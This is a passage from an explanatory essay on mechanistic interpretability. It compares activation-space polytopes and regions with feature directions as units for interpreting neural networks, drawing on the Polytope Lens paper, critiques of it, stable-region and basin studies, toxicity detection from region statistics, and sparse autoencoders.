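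Golden describes these as pilot results, and they cover three prompts in three models. The same results may be possible without the full matrix. If one pair of directions dominates at that layer too, multiplying by the matrix mostly adds the same output direction every time, as ordinary steering does with a single fixed vector. Comparing the two methods on the same prompts would show whether the rest of the matrix contributes anything.

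## Whether polytopes are the right unit for interpreting a network

A local linear model explains one prediction at a time. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithm a network has learned, needs parts that keep their meaning across inputs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) suggested using groups of neighbouring activation regions, or polytopes, as these parts. Later work on language models also uses regions, but mostly much larger ones.

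### Why neurons and directions seemed inadequate

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes the single neuron hard to use as the unit of interpretation, though it is the obvious one to start with. Black and colleagues show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and one in the language model GPT-2 Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

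A direction in a layer's activation space, which combines many neurons, often has a clearer meaning than a single neuron. But a layer with n neurons has only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a network may need to represent more than n features. It can do so by using directions that overlap, which is called superposition.

Suppose five features share a two-dimensional activation space, with directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. We read each feature by taking the inner product of the activation with its direction. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 1, the readings for its two neighbours are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.4 to each reading and applying a ReLU leaves 0.6 for feature 1 and zero for the other four.

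This can fail in two ways:

- If feature 1 has strength 2, its neighbours read 0.62, which is enough to turn their ReLUs on.
- If features 1 and 3 are both active with strength 1, they read only 0.19 each and their ReLUs stay off. Feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62 and is the only one on.

The meaning of a direction therefore depends on how strongly it is active and on what else is active. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations of a hidden layer in InceptionV1 for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They wanted a description that also includes the range of strengths over which a direction keeps its meaning.

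### Groups of polytopes as features

The proposal treats a hidden layer's activation space as the input space of all later layers, whose neurons divide that space into polytopes. Black and colleagues label each polytope by its spline code, which is the activation pattern of those neurons.

A direction has a fixed effect inside one polytope, and crossing a single boundary usually changes the network's formula only slightly, unless some weights are unusually large. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar formulas. Two photographs of cats may have very different pixels, but if a network sends them to nearby polytopes in a late layer, the layers after it will treat them similarly.

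They made three predictions:

1. Small groups of polytopes have a single meaning, even where a direction has several.
2. Boundaries are denser between activations with different meanings than between activations with the same meaning.
3. When we scale an activation, the predicted class changes where boundaries are dense.

### Clusters with a single meaning

To test the first prediction, Black and colleagues ran a standard clustering algorithm on activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small, a small language model. Most clusters had one recognisable theme. For example, some clusters from InceptionV1 contained particular kinds of animal, and some from GPT-2 small contained strings of DNA or words for emotional states.

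Clustering the spline codes also produced meaningful groups, although a code records only which neurons are on. One cluster from an early layer grouped "http" with "https", and one from a later layer grouped different words for the patients in a medical trial. Each neuron's on or off state corresponds to an inequality that the activation satisfies. The many inequalities in a long code confine the activation to a small region, so the code keeps much of the information about the activation's size.

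These clusters are weak evidence for polytopes. Black and colleagues explain them by saying that networks are approximately smooth and so process nearby activations similarly, which would also be true of a network with no sharp boundaries. A more demanding test would measure how far each example lies along one polysemantic direction and check whether the different meanings occupy separate ranges. Black and colleagues clustered whole activation vectors instead.

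### Boundary density and scaling

To test the second prediction, they counted the neurons whose on/off state differed between two images and divided that count by the distance between the two activations. In trained InceptionV1, this ratio was lower for images of the same class than for images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant (t = −14.7), and it grew in later layers. The difference did not appear in an untrained network.

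The untrained network is a useful control because it shows that the extra boundaries come from training. But any classifier has to change its output between classes. If boundary density is only a rough measure of curvature, as Vaintrob argues, we would expect the same result even if polytopes had no special role.

The third prediction was only partly right. As Black and colleagues scaled an activation down, they found a peak in boundary density about halfway to the origin. The peak also appeared when they replaced the activation with random noise, but not in an untrained network. But as they scaled the activation up, the predicted class kept changing in places with few boundaries.

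The prediction can change inside one polytope, even with a single linear formula for each class's score. Suppose scaling an activation by k gives one class a score of k + 2 and another a score of 2k. The first class scores higher for k below 2 and the second for k above 2, although no neuron has switched. Polytope boundaries therefore can't mark the full range over which a direction leads to the same prediction. Black and colleagues conclude that the boundaries seem to mark only the inner edge of that range.

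### Directions that kept their meaning

One experiment in "Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" favours directions over polytopes. It applied non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions with non-negative coefficients, to layer 4 of GPT-2 small. If polytopes mattered as much as a strong version of the paper's proposal implies, even these directions should cross many polytope boundaries and change meaning along the way. Instead, most of them had a single meaning, as in InceptionV1. The formulas of different polytopes must be similar enough for some directions to mean the same thing in all of them.

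Directions also have a practical advantage, because we can combine them. If images vary in ten independent yes-or-no properties, ten directions can describe every image, but clustering would require 1,024 clusters, one for each combination. Black and colleagues note that clustering is like using a dictionary of features in which only one entry can be active at a time. They say they don't know how to break polytopes down into parts that we can understand separately. They suggest looking for combinable parts in the spline codes, but did not try this.

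We can also account for nonlinearities without making polytopes the unit. We can interpret the directions in one layer and the next, and treat the neurons in between as the mechanism that turns the first set into the second. Black and colleagues argue against this kind of view that a list of directions isn't enough, because each combination of directions interferes differently and we can't easily tell which neurons will be on without running the network. The pentagon example supports their argument, since features 1 and 3 together look like feature 2. How often this matters depends on how often features with overlapping directions occur together in real data.

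### Normalisation and scale

Language models complicate the argument from scaling. Most are transformers, which keep a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and add each layer's output to it. Before a layer uses this vector, a normalisation step rescales it to a standard size. If an activation's meaning depended on which polytope it fell in, this rescaling could change the meaning by moving the activation to a different polytope.

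*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, a forum post, uses this to argue for directions. Normalisation sends v and 3v to the same point, so the neurons that receive the result must respond to both in the same way. This holds when v is the whole activation, but it can fail when v is only part of it. Suppose the activation is u + v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, and a neuron computes u's coefficient minus half of v's. After normalisation to length 1, the result is 0.35, so the neuron is on. If we triple v, the result is −0.16 and the neuron is off. Making one feature stronger can therefore change which neurons are on, because the other features become weaker relative to it.

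Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, point out that the neurons in many current language models have no biases. Their boundaries therefore all pass through the origin, so the regions are cones, and multiplying an activation by a positive number keeps it in the same cone. Each region is then a set of directions, so using regions as the unit conflicts less with using directions than it first appears to.

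This argument applies to one layer at a time. The layer reads the normalised vector but adds its output to the original one. If we double the original vector, the layer's output stays the same and makes up a smaller share of the total, so later layers can still respond to the change in scale.

### Single regions as noise

Vaintrob raises a more basic objection in *On polytopes*, building on the comparison between a network's regions and the straight segments of a drawn curve. If we draw y = sin x from 0 to π by joining random points on it, the segment lengths depend mostly on our random choices, so we can learn very little about the sine function from them. Vaintrob adds that the training data are a further source of randomness in a trained network.

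If we join 21 evenly spaced points on the curve, we get a drawing with 20 segments that is never more than about 0.003 below the curve. If we move every breakpoint between the two ends by half a segment and add one more to close the gap, the new drawing is just as accurate. The two drawings have no interior breakpoints in common, yet they never differ by more than about 0.003.

This is a strong argument against reading meaning into the exact shape of one region. It is a weaker argument against Black and colleagues, who propose groups of polytopes as features and measure clusters and densities in their experiments. They would still have to show that we can learn something from the groups that we can't learn from the smooth curve.

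Vaintrob does see promise in piecewise linear structure whose pieces are far larger than activation regions. Deep classifiers tend towards "neural collapse", in which the network's function lines up with the output classes in a roughly piecewise linear way.

### Stable regions in language models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found large regions of a different kind. They recorded the residual stream after the first layer at the last token of each of two prompts, then interpolated between the two vectors in 50 steps. At each step they ran the rest of the model and measured how far its final activation had moved.

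For example, Janiak and colleagues compared two prompts that began "The house at the end of the street was", one ending in "very" and the other in "in". Going from one to the other, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the flat parts stable regions. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily with no jump. They take this to mean that both prompts lie in the same region.

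They repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models, while models with random weights showed almost no jumps.

To compare stable regions with polytopes, they counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that had opposite signs at the two ends of the path. A gate is the part of a neuron that controls how much of its signal passes. Hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates had switched sign, although the path typically crossed only one stable-region boundary. The count leaves out the other layers and any gate that switched and then switched back.

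So most of the boundaries on the path make little difference to the output. A stable region could still be a group of polytopes, as Black and colleagues proposed, but the polytopes alone don't show where it ends, so we have to measure the output.

The evidence is limited, partly because Qwen2's gates are smooth, so a change of sign only approximates a polytope boundary. Janiak and colleagues call their evidence on size indirect, and Gemma models did not show the same pattern. It is also unclear how much the regions reflect meaning. Pairs with very gradual changes consistently shared their last token, even when the rest of the text was unrelated, while pairs with very sharp jumps had different last tokens. After only one layer, the activation may mostly reflect the last token.

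More recent work also finds that models resist small changes to their activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates activations towards chosen directions while keeping their length fixed, which separates the effect of direction from that of length. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) follows curves of activations through the layers and finds that natural activations lie in distinct basins, regions that later layers pull activations towards. Artificial activations with similar statistics do not fit this geometry in the same way.

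The same paper finds that steering a model moves its activations from one basin to another. When the researchers adjusted the steering strength so that activations crossed into a new basin, the model became significantly more likely to produce words in the target language than with a fixed strength. This is some of the best evidence that regions matter in practice, because we can use the boundary to choose the steering strength. But these basins are defined by how activations behave rather than by which neurons are on.

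### Detecting toxic text from region statistics

The on/off states can still be useful in aggregate. Balestriero and colleagues summarise a text with seven numbers per layer. Four measure what share of the neurons is on and how this varies between tokens, and three measure how far the tokens are from the nearest region boundary. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, which makes 224 numbers per text.

A linear classifier that used these numbers to detect toxic text reached an AUC of 99.2%, while the best of six existing detectors reached 82.1%. This test may have been easier than it sounds, because many of the toxic examples were ordinary documents with a toxic sentence inserted at a random place, and a classifier could succeed partly by detecting the abrupt change of subject. On the Jigsaw collection of Wikipedia comments, which has no such insertions, a different classifier using the same numbers reached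 99.88%, compared with 98.85% for the leading entry in a public competition.

Vaintrob suspects that the result reflects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. In Vaintrob's account, RLHF makes a model memorise many special cases about toxic text. The model's function would then bend sharply near those cases, and the region statistics would reflect this bending. Vaintrob warns that this explanation may misread the paper. Balestriero and colleagues also reached an AUC of 98.5% with Mistral-7B, which they say had no RLHF, and this counts against the explanation.

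However, Vaintrob is right that the seven numbers are more like temperature or pressure than like features. They show that toxic text has different overall statistics, but they don't identify a region that represents toxicity or show how the model detects it. Balestriero and colleagues likewise say that such a heavily compressed summary probably suits only coarse distinctions.

### Sparse autoencoders as partitions

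Sparse autoencoders are one way to get combinable parts from a partition. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It converts each activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions for the nonzero entries. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one meaningful feature.

Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, analyse the "TopK" version, which computes μᵢ·x + bᵢ for every feature i and keeps only the K largest results. As long as the same K features win, the autoencoder is a single linear formula. Each choice of K features therefore has its own region, and these regions form a power diagram, which divides space according to distance from a set of centres, with a correction for each centre. The reason is the identity

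‖x − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(μᵢ·x + bᵢ), where αᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖μᵢ‖².

The features with the largest totals are the ones whose centres μᵢ are nearest to x by this corrected distance.

With 1,000 features and K = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten features. Nobody could study that many regions one at a time, but each region is a combination of ten entries from a list of 1,000, a structure that the clusters of Black and colleagues lacked.

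Sharing directions between regions reduces accuracy somewhat. Budd and colleagues show that the most accurate piecewise linear autoencoder would fit a separate set of directions in every region, but then the first number in the code would have unrelated meanings in different regions. In a small test with 100 points in three clusters, the sparse autoencoder had a lower error than replacing each point with its cluster's centre, but a higher error than also fitting a separate line to each cluster.

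A sparse autoencoder's regions differ from those of the network it was trained on, so its features may not be the ones the network uses. Budd and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders had very similar interpretability scores whether they were trained on a transformer with random weights or on a trained transformer. Finding an interpretable feature is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned anything.

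### Regions fitted to activations

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) use separate directions in each region in *From Directions to Regions*, and argue that this is easier to interpret. They describe the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with up to 32,000 overlapping Gaussian clouds, each with a centre and ten local directions. An activation is a centre plus an offset along the local directions. For instance, one cloud covers films, and its local directions distinguish fantasy from detective stories.

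Although these clouds come from the distribution of the activations, not from neurons switching on and off, they support the idea that a concept can cover several neighbouring regions. Shafran and colleagues compared each of 670 clouds with its three nearest neighbours, and 61% shared a theme with at least one of them. One group of neighbouring clouds covered happiness, surprise and other emotions.

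They judged 96% of the content of their descriptions interpretable, weighted by size, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. But the criteria differed, since a local offset counted as interpretable if the nearest examples shared a concept, while an autoencoder feature had to match an existing written description. The steering results are easier to compare. Moving activations towards a cloud's centre worked better than adding an autoencoder direction in most settings, and roughly doubled the median score on Gemma.

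Another test suggests that we need both regions and directions. The regions' centres alone were enough to find where Gemma represents a city's continent, country or language. But for the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions.

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Ma and Wolfinger, 2026) returns to exact polyhedra, but at the output of the model. The last layer gives every token a score that is linear in the hidden vector. The hidden vectors for which "dog" scores highest form a convex polyhedron, and Ma and Wolfinger define the concept "dog" as this polyhedron. These polyhedra are the cells of a power diagram, for the same reason as in a TopK autoencoder with K = 1.

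To interpret a vector in an earlier layer, they run it through the remaining layers, letting the token attend only to itself, and label the whole linear region around the vector with the cell it reaches. However, the highest-scoring token can change inside a linear region, as in the example with scores k + 2 and 2k, so the label applies to the vector rather than the region. The label also describes what the model would have predicted without further information from other tokens, which may differ from what the vector contributes in normal use.

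Defining concepts as cells has brought only a small gain so far. When Ma and Wolfinger trained a linear classifier to separate animals from plants in the model Phi-2, the error was 11.1% with their definition and 12.1% with an earlier one based on vectors. On Gemma-2-2B, the earlier definition had the lower error, 8.7% against 10.8%.

### Polytopes made of feature directions

In research on superposition, "polytope" refers instead to the shape formed by a network's feature directions. Black and colleagues describe work by Elhage and colleagues on small networks that store more features than they have dimensions. Training pushes the feature directions apart to reduce interference, and they settle into regular shapes such as the pentagon in the example above. The corners of this polytope are directions the network has learned, which we can read off its weights, whereas the sides of an activation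 region are places where neurons switch.

The pentagon example contains both kinds of polytope. The five feature directions are the corners of one polytope, a large pentagon. The five ReLUs that read the features switch along five lines, which divide the plane into 16 activation regions. The middle region is a smaller pentagon where all five ReLUs are off. Each corner of the large pentagon lies in a different triangular region just outside the small one, where only that feature's ReLU is on. The other ten regions extend to infinity, and each has at least two ReLUs on.

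Researchers have also reported polytopes of concept directions in large language models, with related concepts at the corners. Ma and Wolfinger cite a 2025 study by Golechha and colleagues, which found that such shapes arise in high-dimensional spaces even for random sets of unrelated concepts. Such a polytope is therefore evidence about how a model organises concepts only if it differs from those that random sets produce.
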